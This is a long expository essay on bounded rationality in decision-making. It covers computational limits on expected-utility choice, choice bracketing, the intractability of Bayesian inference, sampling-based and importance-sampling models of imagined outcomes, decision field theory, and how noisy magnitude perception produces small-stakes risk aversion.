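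They also consider the familiar defence that people only choose *as if* they maximized expected utility. They reply that if someone's choices match the answers to an intractable problem, that person has solved it, whatever went on in their head. *Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara 2021) describes a result by Federico Echenique, Daniel Golovin and Adam Wierman that limits this reply. The result concerns shoppers who choose goods within a budget, without risk. If a finite record of purchases fits some utility function, it also fits one that is easy to maximize, so the shopper may have been solving an easier problem than the one the observer had in mind.

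### What a consistent and tractable chooser looks like

Camara found that risk changes this. In his model, a person makes n decisions, each from its own small menu, and cares about the combined result. There is no budget, so a choice from one menu doesn't limit the options on the others. He calls a pattern of choices rational if it maximizes the expected value of some continuous utility function, and tractable if an algorithm could make those choices in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the menus' description.

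In one of his examples, a person can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils. She is offered two fruits and chooses, for each, whether to receive it if a single coin toss lands heads or if it lands tails. If she picks heads for one and tails for the other, she is sure to get a fruit, which is worth 1 to her. If she picks heads for both, she has an even chance of getting two fruits or none, so the plan is worth 0.5. Someone who considers each fruit separately sees no difference between heads and tails, and may choose the worse plan.

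With many fruits and many possible events instead of one coin toss, this becomes a known NP-hard puzzle. The aim of the puzzle is to satisfy as many conditions as possible from a list, where each has the form "A is true or B is false". Camara matches each condition to an equally likely event, and each true-or-false answer to a choice about one fruit. An event brings her some fruit exactly when her choices satisfy its condition. Her expected utility is the share of conditions satisfied, so a fast way to maximize it would also solve the puzzle quickly.

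His first theorem extends this to every utility function that treats the decisions as interchangeable. If P ≠ NP, a person can be both rational and tractable only if her utility is a sum with a separate term for each decision. She then makes each decision as if in isolation, which is called narrow choice bracketing. If she is an investor who cares only about total income, her utility must be linear in that income, so she must be indifferent to risk.

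When decisions aren't interchangeable, some of them can interact without making the choice intractable. A person's needs for sunscreen and for a winter coat don't affect each other directly, but both depend on where she lives. She can work out the best purchases for each city and then compare the cities. With two cities and twenty yes-or-no purchases, that takes 40 small decisions and one comparison, instead of searching through 2,097,152 combinations. Camara calls this dynamic choice bracketing. He proves in his second theorem that the utility of a rational, tractable person must allow this kind of shortcut, which requires the network of interactions between decisions to stay sparse as the number of decisions grows.

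### When consistency costs more than it is worth

Many people's aims don't have this form. Camara (2020), in *High-Dimensional Decision Theory*, gives the example of an insurer that accepts or rejects contracts and values its total income on a logarithmic scale. If it judges each contract separately, it may insure many houses that could all burn in the same summer.

Camara's last theorem shows that, for a large class of aims with diminishing returns, no rule that is both rational and tractable can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible result as the number of decisions grows. However, a simple rule that breaks the rationality axioms can guarantee half of the best possible result.

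The menu in his proof can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose there are 102 equally likely states and 100 decisions, and a person's utility is the square root of her total winnings. In decision 1, she can take £1 in state 1 or £1 in both state 101 and state 102. In decision 2, she can take £1 in state 2 or £1 in both state 101 and state 102, and so on. A narrow bracketer chooses states 101 and 102 every time because that gives her two chances of winning £1 instead of one. She wins £100 in those two states and nothing in the others, so her expected utility is 2/102 × 10, or about 0.20.

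A person following the simple rule makes the decisions in order, taking earlier choices into account and assuming that later ones will bring nothing. In decision 1, they choose the last two states. In decision 2, a second pound in those states would add 0.41 of a unit in each of the two, while a first pound in state 2 would add a whole unit, so they choose state 2. They continue to spread the winnings in this way and end with an expected utility of 101/102, or about 0.99, the best possible here. With 10,000 decisions of the same kind, the narrow bracketer would get only 2% of the best result.

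These percentages depend on giving utility 0 to winning nothing, and the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary. Camara's second result avoids this problem. A person can compute what any rational, tractable rule would choose and what the simple rule would choose, then take whichever is better by her own aims. She does at least as well as the rational rule on every menu, and sometimes much better. But her choices no longer maximize the expected value of any one utility function.

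When someone breaks the axioms, an observer therefore can't conclude that she has made a mistake she should correct. The violation comes from her limited capacity, since with unlimited computation she would maximize her real expected utility and satisfy the axioms. But with the capacity she has, becoming consistent could make her worse off by her own standards. Perfectly consistent choices can also mislead the observer, because the utility function inferred from them may describe a shortcut she uses rather than what she values.

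### Do people bracket their choices?

Camara proved what rational and tractable choices must look like, but not whether real people make them. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) asked people to consider two hypothetical decisions together, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of those asked, 73% chose the sure gain and the risky loss. That combination gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they turned down give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way.

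In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (2009), Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker showed that unless a narrow bracketer's attitude to risk stays exactly the same however rich she is, some pair of independent decisions will lead her into this trap, where she chooses a combination that is worse than another she could have had. They also calculated how much money a person with given preferences can lose through one such pair. When they ran a version of the original problem for real money, 28% of participants chose the inferior combination.

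These experiments show that people fail to bracket broadly, but people could fail to do so without bracketing narrowly. Andrew Ellis and David Freeman (2024), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, tested for both narrow and broad bracketing. Their participants divided money between risky assets, divided money between other people, and shopped for goods whose payoffs the experimenters had fixed. Some tasks had two parts that counted towards the same payment. A narrow bracketer treats each part as if it stood alone, while a broad bracketer cares only about the combined total. Across the three experiments, 40–43% of participants made choices consistent with narrow bracketing and 0–16% made choices consistent with broad bracketing. When Ellis and Freeman adjusted for the range of behaviour each model allows, narrow bracketing best described 74% of participants, broad bracketing 13% and something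 in between 6%.

Intractability can't be the whole explanation, because a pair of two-way choices has only four combinations. People may bracket small problems out of a habit that serves them well in large ones, or they may not think of combining the parts.

### Why a rough probability can be as hard as an exact one

So far the probabilities have been given. Working them out from evidence is a separate problem, and even approximating them is NP-hard in general. Cognitive scientists who model the mind as a calculator of probabilities often say that it only approximates them, but Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij (2011) object in *Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure* that this doesn't remove the difficulty.

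To see why, suppose that forty facts about the Cardiff firm are each as likely to be true as false. A long list of conditions links them in threes, such as "the firm is hiring, or the manager is leaving, or the lease has run out". Ruth can easily estimate the probability that all the conditions hold by simulating 10,000 random sets of facts and counting how many meet every condition. Her estimate will usually be within one percentage point of the true probability. But she can't tell a probability of zero from one in a billion this way.

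Now suppose Ruth learns from a reliable insider that all the conditions hold, and asks how likely the first fact is to be true. A method that was always off by less than 0.5 would be very crude, but an estimate above 0.5 would still show that the fact can be true, and any other estimate would show that it can be false. Ruth could set the fact to that value, ask about the second fact given the first, and continue through all forty. She would then have a combination of true and false facts that meets every condition. Finding such a combination is 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. A fast method for crude estimates would therefore solve 3-SAT fast, so if P ≠ NP, no such method works in all cases.

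The difficulty disappears when the facts have a simple structure. If interest rates affect sales, sales affect hiring and hiring affects promotions, Ruth can go along the chain and carry one probability forward at each step. A chain of twenty yes-or-no facts takes about forty multiplications, although it has over a million possible states. The same method works for branching trees. Treewidth measures how far a network of dependencies is from being a tree. For yes-or-no facts, the standard method needs tables with about 2^(w+1) entries, where w is the treewidth, so a tree needs 4 entries and a network with a treewidth of 20 needs about two million.

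### What the 2026 refutation changed

Kwisthout, Hans Bodlaender and Linda van der Gaag claimed in 2010 that low treewidth is also necessary, so that no method could be efficient on densely connected networks, whatever their probabilities. They assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes time that grows at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. This is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

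In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that refutes the hypothesis. According to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, the exponent in its running time grows like n log log n / √(log n), which is slightly slower than n. The running time is still far from a fixed power of n, so P ≠ NP remains open. Fortnow also notes that the results derived from the hypothesis aren't necessarily false. They are now unproven, and some may be proved another way.

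| Result | Assumption | Standing now |
|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable decisions require narrow bracketing | P ≠ NP | Unaffected |
| Other decisions require dynamic bracketing | Exponential Time Hypothesis, in a version that allows advance preparation | Partly unsupported |
| No rational, tractable rule guarantees a fixed fraction | NP ⊄ P/poly | Appears to stand |
| Approximate inference is hard in general | P ≠ NP | Unaffected |
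| Efficient inference needs low treewidth | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Unsupported |

Most of Camara's second theorem still holds under the weaker assumption NP ⊄ P/poly, which means that NP-hard problems would stay hard even with a reasonably short set of hints prepared in advance for each problem size. Camara measures interactions by the size of the largest cluster in which every decision connects with every other, after merging some neighbouring decisions. His theorem limits this size to growing no faster than the logarithm of n. The weaker assumption still rules out clusters that grow like a power of n, such as √n, but not those that grow like the square of log n. Camara's printed proof about guaranteed fractions uses the logarithmic limit, but the weaker limit seems to be enough and only makes the fraction shrink a little more slowly.

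Researchers have also looked for replacement assumptions. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, return to a hypothesis from 1990. It allows the new algorithm but rules out any whose running time is exponential in the input's length raised to a fixed power below 1, such as 0.99. They show that many of the old results still hold under this hypothesis, with slightly weaker bounds. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, uses another standard conjecture to recover several limits involving treewidth, for tasks such as colouring a network so that neighbours differ. The 2010 claim about inference would need a separate argument.

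None of this gives anyone a faster way to make decisions. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that reaches that size.

### Hard cases and ordinary ones

All these results concern the worst case. A problem counts as intractable even if only a few of its cases are hard, and people may rarely face those. For several NP-hard problems, the hardest cases are concentrated in a narrow range, and little is known about whether everyday decisions fall in that range. Bossaerts and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that many of the real-world cases researchers have examined turned out to be hard.

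In *Tractable Choice*, Camara answers that the objection is really to the definition of rationality. A method might take a minute in 99% of cases and a year in the rest. A sensible person using it would stop after a minute and, if she had no answer, choose something reasonable. She would always decide in time and be right 99% of the time. But expected utility theory requires the best choice in every case, so she isn't rational by its definition.

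I think this answer defends the theorems but concedes most of what matters to someone like Ruth, who wants a small loss and doesn't need to be right every time. The theorems also describe what happens as the number of decisions grows without limit. Camara points out that for any fixed list of menus, a tractable rule could memorize the best answers. He considers large numbers the realistic case, since even a grocery store offers hundreds or thousands of products. But if most of those products barely affect one another, like napkins and chicken, Ruth can treat them separately and lose very little.

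## How good are decisions based on a few imagined outcomes?

Ruth won't average over 1,024 states in her head, but she can imagine a few of them. She pictures a year in Leeds with a fair manager and a long commute, then a year there in which her partner can't find work, and so on. Then she averages how much she would like each. This is called sampling, which means estimating an average from a few cases drawn from memory or imagination. In its ordinary form, each state is drawn in proportion to its probability, so a state with a 10% chance makes up about a tenth of the draws.

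The error depends on how much the values vary and how many cases Ruth imagines, and hardly at all on how many states there are. Suppose Leeds is truly worth 70 and Cardiff 60, with single years varying around those averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20. If Ruth imagines one year in each city and picks the city with the better year, she will choose Leeds 64% of the time. Imagining ten years in each raises this to 87%, and a hundred makes it almost certain. Her average loss is 3.6 units with one year each and 1.3 with ten, compared with 5 for a coin toss. She can do better by imagining both jobs under the same circumstances, such as the same rise in interest rates, because effects common to both jobs then cancel out.

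### Why one draw goes a long way

*One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) calculates how much worse decisions based on a few imagined outcomes are than ideal ones. It starts with choices in which one option turns out right and the other wrong, such as whether to drive to the airport by the bridge or the tunnel. Let p be the probability, given everything the driver knows, that the bridge is faster. An ideal driver takes the route that is more likely to be faster, and is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. A driver who imagines a single morning's traffic takes whichever route was faster that morning.

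The bridge is faster on the imagined morning with probability p, and it is faster on the real morning with probability p, so this driver is right with probability p² + (1 − p)². If p is 0.7, that is 58%, against 70% for the ideal driver. Suppose p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Then p² and (1 − p)² each average 1/3, so the driver is right 66.7% of the time. The ideal driver's chance of being right is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, which averages 75%.

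With three imagined mornings, the majority favours the bridge with probability 3p² − 2p³, and the same averaging gives 70%. For any odd number n of imagined mornings, the result falls short of 75% by 1/(4(n + 2)).

| Imagined cases | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 21 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right choices | 50% | 66.7% | 70% | 71.4% | 73.9% | 75% |

The first imagined case brings two thirds of the improvement that any amount of thought could bring. If imagining takes time, stopping there can be the best policy. Suppose someone faces a long queue of such decisions. Each takes ten seconds to carry out, plus one second for each imagined case. In an hour, they could make 360 decisions by guessing and get 180 right. With one imagined case each, they would make 327 and get 218 right. With three, they would make 277 and get only 194 right. If a wrong choice loses as much as a right one gains,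 one case and three give about the same total. Vul and colleagues found that one case is also best over a wide range of timings when there are up to 32 options, although more options make extra cases more worthwhile.

This argument depends on there being a queue of other decisions to spend the saved time on. Ruth will accept only one job, and the hours she saves by basing her choice on one imagined year won't bring her another pair of offers. Vul and colleagues also assume that cases come to mind with the right probabilities, but Kwisthout and colleagues showed that generating cases with those probabilities can be the intractable part of the problem.

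There is some evidence that people decide from a few imagined outcomes. When people learn that a cake has been in the oven for 45 minutes and predict its total baking time, the typical answer is close to the best estimate from real baking times, but individual answers vary about as much as the possible times do. Each person may be recalling only one or two cakes, though answers would also vary if people had baked different cakes. In another common experiment, one lever pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%, and people often pull the first lever on about 70% of trials instead of every time, as they would if they based each choice on one draw. Vul and colleagues compared 25 such studies and estimated how many draws per decision would account for the choices in each. The estimates were higher in studies where choosing carefully earned more money (a correlation of 0.61), although the stakes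 were only cents.

### When the disaster doesn't come to mind

In the choice between the bridge and the tunnel, all that matters is whether the answer is right or wrong. Ordinary sampling does much worse when an unlikely outcome matters enormously. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018), in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, consider Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver. The player survives with probability 5/6 and gets a thrill worth 1, while dying is worth −1,000,000,000. A person who draws n ordinary samples has a (5/6)ⁿ chance of never imagining death, in which case they accept the game. They need 51 samples to bring that chance below one in 10,000.

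Riding a motorcycle without a helmet is harder to judge. Suppose it carries a one-in-a-million chance of the same disaster, and everything else about the ride changes utility by at most 1 unit. The expected utility is about −1,000, so the rider should clearly wear the helmet. But the rider would have to imagine about 693,000 rides to have a 50% chance of thinking of the disaster.

The remedy that Lieder and colleagues propose is importance sampling, in which a person draws some outcomes more often than their probability warrants and then corrects for it. If an outcome with probability P(o) comes up with frequency q(o), each draw of it gets the weight P(o)/q(o). The estimate is the weighted sum of the utilities divided by the sum of the weights. With s draws, its expected squared error is roughly

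(1/s) × Σ P(o)² × (U(o) − EU)² / q(o)

where EU is the true expected utility.

To find the best frequencies, write a(o) for P(o) × |U(o) − EU|, so that the sum becomes Σ a(o)²/q(o). Shifting a little frequency from one outcome to another reduces the sum whenever a/q is larger for the outcome that gains. No shift helps once a/q is the same for every outcome. The best frequencies are therefore proportional to a:

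q(o) ∝ P(o) × |U(o) − EU|

A person should draw each outcome in proportion to its probability times its distance from the expected utility.

When there are only two outcomes, this rule draws each of them half the time, whatever their probabilities, because their probability-weighted distances from the expected utility are equal. In Russian roulette, the expected utility is about −167 million. Survival is 167 million above that with probability 5/6, and death is 833 million below it with probability 1/6, so both products are 139 million. The probability that death doesn't come up in 14 draws is now 1/2¹⁴, or about one in 16,000, so 14 samples are enough where 51 were needed before. For the motorcycle, a single draw now has an even chance of being death, which took 693,000 draws before.

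Refusing Russian roulette is an easy test, though, because someone who refused every risk would pass it. A better test is an injection that brings a benefit worth 1 but has a one-in-a-million chance of a reaction worth −100,000. Its expected utility is about 0.9, so it is worth having. A person who draws one ordinary sample correctly accepts it almost every time. Under the new rule, one sample is equally likely to be the reaction or the benefit, as with any gamble that has two outcomes, so the person refuses half the time. With 14 samples, the weights correct for how often the reaction is drawn, and the person accepts 99.9% of the time. The rule minimizes error when there are enough draws for the weights to make this correction.

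### Does the method need the answer it is looking for?

The formula for the best frequencies contains the expected utility, which is what the person wants to estimate. An earlier paper by Lieder, Hsu and Griffiths, *The high availability of extreme events serves resource-rational decision-making*, acknowledged this and proposed guessing that the expected utility is 0. With that guess, a person draws outcomes in proportion to their probability times the size of their utility. In Russian roulette, nearly every draw is then death, and Lieder and colleagues report that one sample is enough. The estimate from that sample is about six times too pessimistic, but it leads to the right choice.

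Guessing 0 also makes the arithmetic simple. Each weight is then proportional to 1/|U(o)|, so multiplying the utility by its weight leaves only the utility's sign. To compare two options, a person imagines a few events, notes which option does better in each, and picks the one that wins more often. Important events count for more because they come to mind more often. On average, the option with the higher expected utility comes out ahead.

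In an example from Lieder and colleagues, a person can have $1 for certain or a ticket that wins $99 one time in ten and otherwise loses $1. If utility is proportional to money, the ticket is 98 better than the sure dollar when it wins and 2 worse when it loses. When outcomes come to mind in proportion to their probability times the size of this difference, winning has a weight of 0.1 × 98 = 9.8 and losing 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the person imagines winning about 84% of the time. Someone who imagines two outcomes this way, and flips a coin if they favor different options, will choose the ticket, which is the better option, about 84% of the time. Averaging two outcomes sampled by their actual probabilities would lead to that choice only 19% of the time.

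A more serious version of the objection is that the person seems to need the utility of every outcome in advance to know how often to draw it. Lieder and colleagues answer that memory can set these frequencies as outcomes happen. Each experience leaves a trace whose strength is proportional to how far its utility was from what the person had come to expect, and stronger traces come to mind more often. Suppose a gambler has lost $1 on 1,345 occasions and won $1,000 once, which is an average loss of 26 cents. Each loss is 74 cents below that average, so the losses have a combined strength of about 1,000, roughly the same as the single win. The win therefore comes to mind half the time, as the formula requires, and the gambler doesn't have to survey the outcomes first.

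I think this answer works well for gamblers but poorly for Ruth, because she has never lived in Cardiff. It also doesn't cover Russian roulette, because players who lose don't survive to remember it. In such cases, the strong traces have to come from other people's stories or from imagination, and they may not have the right strength.

A wrong guess about the expected utility can also do harm. Someone used to outcomes worth 1 might use that as the reference point when considering the injection. The benefit matches that reference point, so it never comes to mind. They think only of the reaction and refuse. If they use 0 instead, the reaction comes up in 9% of draws and they usually accept.

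Nobandegani, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues (2018), in *Over-representation of Extreme Events in Decision-Making*, object that the rule ignores how much time a person has. Lieder and colleagues reduced only the random scatter of the estimate, which is most of the error when there are many draws. With few draws, its systematic bias matters too. Nobandegani and colleagues propose

q(o) ∝ P(o) × d × √(1 + 1/(d√s))

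where d is |U(o) − EU| and s is the number of draws. The square root approaches 1 as s grows, so the two rules agree for someone with plenty of time. A hurried person should draw ordinary outcomes more often than Lieder and colleagues recommend. With two draws, the extra factor is 1.31 for an outcome 1 unit from the average and 1.004 for one 100 units away.

With just two draws, this rule reproduces a well-known pattern in choices between a gamble and its average payoff. People tend to gamble on a small chance of a gain but prefer a certain gain to a likely one, and for losses they do the reverse. Lieder and colleagues also reproduce the pattern, but only by assuming that the mind represents utilities with random noise. But the new rule doesn't remove the circularity, because it still contains the expected utility, which Nobandegani and colleagues also set to 0. Its extra factor also depends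 on the unit of utility, which is arbitrary. If Ruth multiplied all her utilities by 100, she would have to imagine different things under the rule, which only makes sense if the mind measures utility on some fixed scale. The rule changes almost nothing in Russian roulette, where both distances are enormous.

### What people remember, estimate and choose

If extreme outcomes leave stronger memory traces, people should recall them more readily, overestimate how often they occur, and give them too much weight in choices. Lieder and colleagues tested all three predictions.

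To test the model's predictions about memory, they used an experiment by Christopher Madan, Elliot Ludvig and Marcia Spetch, in which people repeatedly chose between doors that won or lost them points. One door led to +40 or 0 with equal probability, and another to −40 or 0. Afterwards, participants reported the first outcome that came to mind for each door. They named the extreme outcome more often than the 0, although both had been equally frequent. The model, which assumed four draws per decision, predicted that the extreme outcome would come to mind first 65% of the time for the +40 door and 71% for the −40 door. Participants' biases were in the same direction but often weaker.

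In a survey about frequency, 100 people estimated how many American adults had experienced each of 37 events in 2015 and rated how extreme each event was. They tended to overestimate the more extreme events by more (a rank correlation of 0.46, after 22 inattentive participants were excluded). Their estimates were about 160 times too high for murders and about ten times too high for suicides, but only 4% too low for headaches. However, they slightly underestimated major injuries and serious illnesses, which they rated 85% extreme. The extreme events were also mostly rare, and people tend to overestimate small numbers of any kind, so the door experiment, in which the outcomes were equally frequent, is better evidence.

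In the earlier version of the frequency study, participants overestimated the frequency of murder by a factor of 972. They had to say how many of 1,000 randomly chosen adults had experienced each event. I suspect this wording explains part of the difference, since even an answer of one in 1,000 is about 20 times the actual murder rate.

Lieder and colleagues fitted the sampling model to one set of gambles from a prediction contest and tested it on 60 others. It predicted the majority's choice in 87% of the problems, compared with 93% for cumulative prospect theory, a standard model in which people distort stated probabilities. But the sampling model more accurately predicted how many people chose each option, with a mean squared error of 0.027 against 0.084. The two best models had errors of about 0.012. In a similar contest where people learned the odds by trying the gambles, an extended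 version of the sampling model predicted the majority's choice in 90% of the problems.

The model also helps explain the choices that embarrassed Savage. In one version, people choose between a certain $2,400 and a gamble that pays $2,500 with probability 0.33, $2,400 with probability 0.66 and nothing with probability 0.01. The 1% chance of missing $2,400 accounts for 42% of the model's draws, and noise often hides the small $100 advantage, so the model chooses the certain payment 56% of the time. When both options lose their 66% chance of $2,400, the imbalance disappears and the model chooses the $2,500 gamble 50.4% of the time. People show a much stronger reversal. The model also does not reproduce some other familiar inconsistencies, including circular preferences among gambles whose probabilities differ only slightly.

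Another weakness is that the best-fitting number of imagined outcomes ranged from one to ten across experiments. If imagining an outcome takes little time or effort, people should imagine more of them and show less bias than they do. Lieder and colleagues acknowledge that without measuring that time and effort separately, they can show only that such biases could be a good use of limited resources.

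### Rare outcomes that people have seen for themselves

People usually give rare outcomes too much weight when they read the odds of a gamble, and too little when they learn the odds by experience. Ordinary sampling easily explains the second pattern, because a few remembered cases will probably not include the rare outcome.

*Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* (Mason, Ludvig and colleagues, 2023) tested how people choose when an outcome is both rare and extreme. In the experiment, 250 students chose between pairs of doors and saw what both doors paid each time. One door paid a fixed amount. The other, risky door had the same average payoff, but 10% of the time it paid something other than its usual amount. The table compares how often participants chose the risky door in the second half of the experiment with how often someone who recalls three ordinary samples would choose it.

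| Risky door | Fixed door | Three ordinary samples | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of +40, otherwise 0 | +4 | 27% | 24% |
| 10% chance of −40, otherwise 0 | −4 | 73% | 79% |
| 90% chance of +40, otherwise 0 | +36 | 73% | 91% |
| 90% chance of −40, otherwise 0 | −36 | 27% | 7% |

In every row, participants chose as if the rare outcome were rarer than it was. This tendency was weaker in the first two rows, where the rare outcome was also one of the most extreme in the experiment, so extremity had some effect, but much less than rarity. If participants had drawn outcomes in proportion to probability times distance from the door's average, they would have drawn the rare outcome half the time and chosen each door about equally often.

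Mason and colleagues improved the overall pattern of their three-sample model by raising the chance of drawing an extreme outcome by 5%. If that means five percentage points, the change moves the model's predictions closer to what participants did in the last two rows but further away in the first two. The experiment also can't measure how much people lose by sampling this way, because the two doors in each pair were worth the same on average.

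Underweighting a rare outcome can lead to bad decisions when its value differs from that of common outcomes. A rider who has made 5,000 safe trips has plenty of evidence about ordinary trips but almost none about disastrous ones. Remembering extreme outcomes more strongly can't help until the rider has at least one in memory.

People behave differently when they can see the odds and choose which cases to examine. Cao and Scheibehenne (2025), in *The impact of distribution properties on sampling behavior*, showed 145 people bar charts of customer ratings from one to five stars. Participants could click on bars up to 10 or 20 times, seeing the score of one review from the chosen bar each time, and then estimated the average score. When one bar held only 1% of the reviews, they spent 11–12% of their clicks on it. When all five bars were equal, they didn't favor the bars at the ends and clicked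 slightly more on the middle one.

Participants don't seem to have sampled by distance from the average. By my calculation, that rule would have given the rare bar about 3% of the clicks, and each end of the flat chart about a third. Cao and Scheibehenne think that participants wanted to see the full range of scores. If participants made half their clicks in proportion to the bars and spread the other half equally across them, the rare bar would get 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.5% of the clicks, which is close to its actual share. However, the scores had no value to participants in themselves, so the study is weak evidence about how people remember a crash or a jackpot.

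Participants also partly corrected for oversampling the rare cases. They gave those cases less weight, as importance sampling requires, but didn't reduce the weight enough. Their estimates for the lopsided charts were off by about 9% of the scale, compared with about 14% if they had just averaged the scores they saw.

### Attention that moves until one option is ahead

A person doesn't have to decide in advance how many outcomes to imagine. In decision field theory, which the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993, a person's attention moves from one possible event to another. The person adds up the differences between the options' payoffs in those events and chooses an option once its lead reaches a threshold. The threshold is higher for more important decisions.

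Kaj Sotala (2010), in *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, explains the theory with an example. Option A pays 200 if one event happens and −200 if another does, while B pays −500 and 500. If the first event has a probability of 0.6, A is worth 40 on average and B −100. Each moment of attention to the first event adds 700 in A's favor, and each moment of attention to the second adds 700 in B's favor. The results below assume that attention goes to each event in proportion to its probability and that each moment is independent of the last.

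| Lead needed, in steps of 700 | Average moments of attention | Chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 4 | 69% |
| 5 | 19 | 88% |
| 10 | 48 | 98% |

As the threshold rises, choices approach those of expected utility theory, provided that each event's average share of attention matches its probability. The average gain in A's lead per step is then the difference between the two expected utilities, and over enough steps these gains outweigh the random variation. An initial leaning towards one option, such as the status quo, matters when the person decides quickly but has less effect as the threshold rises. But if earlier moments of attention gradually lose their weight in the total, someone deciding at a deadline relies mainly on the last few, and extra time eventually stops helping.

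If attention doesn't follow the probabilities, thinking longer can make decisions worse. Someone who attends to the first event only 40% of the time will choose A on 40% of occasions after one step, but on fewer than 2% with a threshold of ten. Busemeyer and Townsend's full theory allows for such attention. In it, people attend more to consequences as they come closer to acting, and the increase is usually steeper for punishments than for rewards. When attention favours large payoffs, their size counts twice, because each moment of attention adds the full payoff to the lead. The tally that Lieder and colleagues recommend avoids this double counting by giving every draw the same weight.

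Sotala used the theory to argue that talking about a person's utility function is usually a mistake. Sotala granted that some very complicated function might describe anyone's preferences in principle, but argued that a model with shifting attention, starting biases and thresholds describes people more realistically and is less likely to mislead. Sotala had learned of the theory only two days earlier and didn't vouch for it.

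The post itself contains the best reply, which is that all these additions are "just artifacts of being a bounded agent" who can't calculate the utilities precisely. Sotala agreed, which left the question of which description is more useful for thinking about people as they are. One commenter answered that economists can predict a good deal with the simpler one, such as how buyers respond to a price rise. Another found the theory encouraging because it separates what people want from noise and shifts of attention, but thought this might be too optimistic.

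I think the reply succeeds against most of the theory. Decision field theory takes the payoffs as given, so it can't by itself show that people lack utilities. Random attention and starting biases are capacity limits in the sense used here, since their effects shrink when a person has more time. It's less clear whether the extra attention to punishments is a capacity limit, because someone who learned they had been dwelling on a loss might want to correct for it, or might say that the loss deserves the attention.

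Sotala's last point is harder to answer. Even decision field theory assumes that an outcome is always worth the same to a person once it arrives, which Sotala considered plainly untrue. Suppose Ruth values the same imagined year in Leeds at 80 on Monday and 60 on Thursday. If her mood is distorting a settled value, averaging over more days will bring her closer to it. But if what she wants has changed, the average of 70 may not match what the year is worth to her on any day.

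## How does noise in the mind distort estimates of utility and probability?

Ruth may value the same imagined year in Leeds differently on Monday and Thursday. Choices vary like this even when nothing has to be imagined. People offered the same gamble several times in an hour, with every amount and probability on the screen, will often accept it on some occasions and refuse it on others. Psychologists call this random variation noise. It would do little harm if it averaged out over many choices, but it can also push estimates consistently in one direction. A person may then seem to have unusual values when they only have imprecise estimates.

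### Why a large amount seems smaller

People who glance at two clouds of dots can tell 130 dots from 100 about as reliably as 26 from 20. Their accuracy depends on the ratio of the two numbers rather than their difference. This would happen if the mind recorded the logarithm of each number plus a random error whose typical size was the same for every number. People seem to treat written numbers similarly when they judge quickly instead of calculating. For example, when they estimate the prices of products, the spread of their answers grows in proportion to the price.

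*Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2021) applied this idea to gambles. A person chooses between C dollars for certain and a gamble that pays X dollars with probability p and otherwise nothing. Their mind records two readings, r_X and r_C, which are log X and log C plus independent errors with standard deviation ν. They also expect the logarithms of the amounts they meet to vary around a typical value with standard deviation σ.

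If a reading is unusually high, noise has probably pushed it up, so the best estimate lies somewhere between the reading and the typical value. On the logarithmic scale, the best estimate keeps a share β of the reading's distance from the typical value, where

β = σ² / (σ² + ν²)

Converted back into dollars, the best estimate of X is a constant times e^(βr_X), and the best estimate of C is the same constant times e^(βr_C). A person who only wants the most money on average should therefore take the gamble when p × e^(βr_X) is greater than e^(βr_C). Taking logarithms and dividing by β turns this into

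r_X − r_C > (1/β) × log(1/p)

The difference between the readings is log(X/C) on average, so the person takes the gamble more than half the time only if

X/C > (1/p)^(1/β)

Without noise, β is 1 and the threshold is 1/p, which makes the bet fair. With noise, β is less than 1 and the person demands more than that. For a 58% chance of winning, the threshold rises as follows:

| Noise (ν) as a share of σ | β | X/C needed |
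|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.72 |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 1.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.97 |

When β is 0.8, someone choosing between $10 for certain and a 58% chance of a larger prize will gamble half the time if the prize is $19.76, although $17.24 would be fair. Their utility is linear in money, but they appear risk-averse because a prize 1.98 times the sure amount typically seems only 1.72 times as large. Halving the noise would lower the threshold to 1.78 times the sure amount, so by the definitions used here their caution comes from a capacity limit.

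The usual explanation of such caution, that each extra dollar adds less utility than the last, works badly for small amounts. Someone with $50,000 whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth would want only about a tenth of a cent more than the fair $17.24. The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that a utility function curved enough to explain why people refuse small bets would also make them refuse absurdly favourable large ones. In the noise model, people demand the same percentage extra at every scale, so the extra can be noticeable at $10 and still be reasonable at $10,000.

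### Twenty students and a 58% chance

Khaw and colleagues gave 20 Columbia University students this kind of choice several hundred times each. The sure amount ranged from $5.55 to $31.40, and the prize was between one and four times as large. The researchers chose awkward amounts and a 58% chance so that the students would judge by feel instead of doing the arithmetic.

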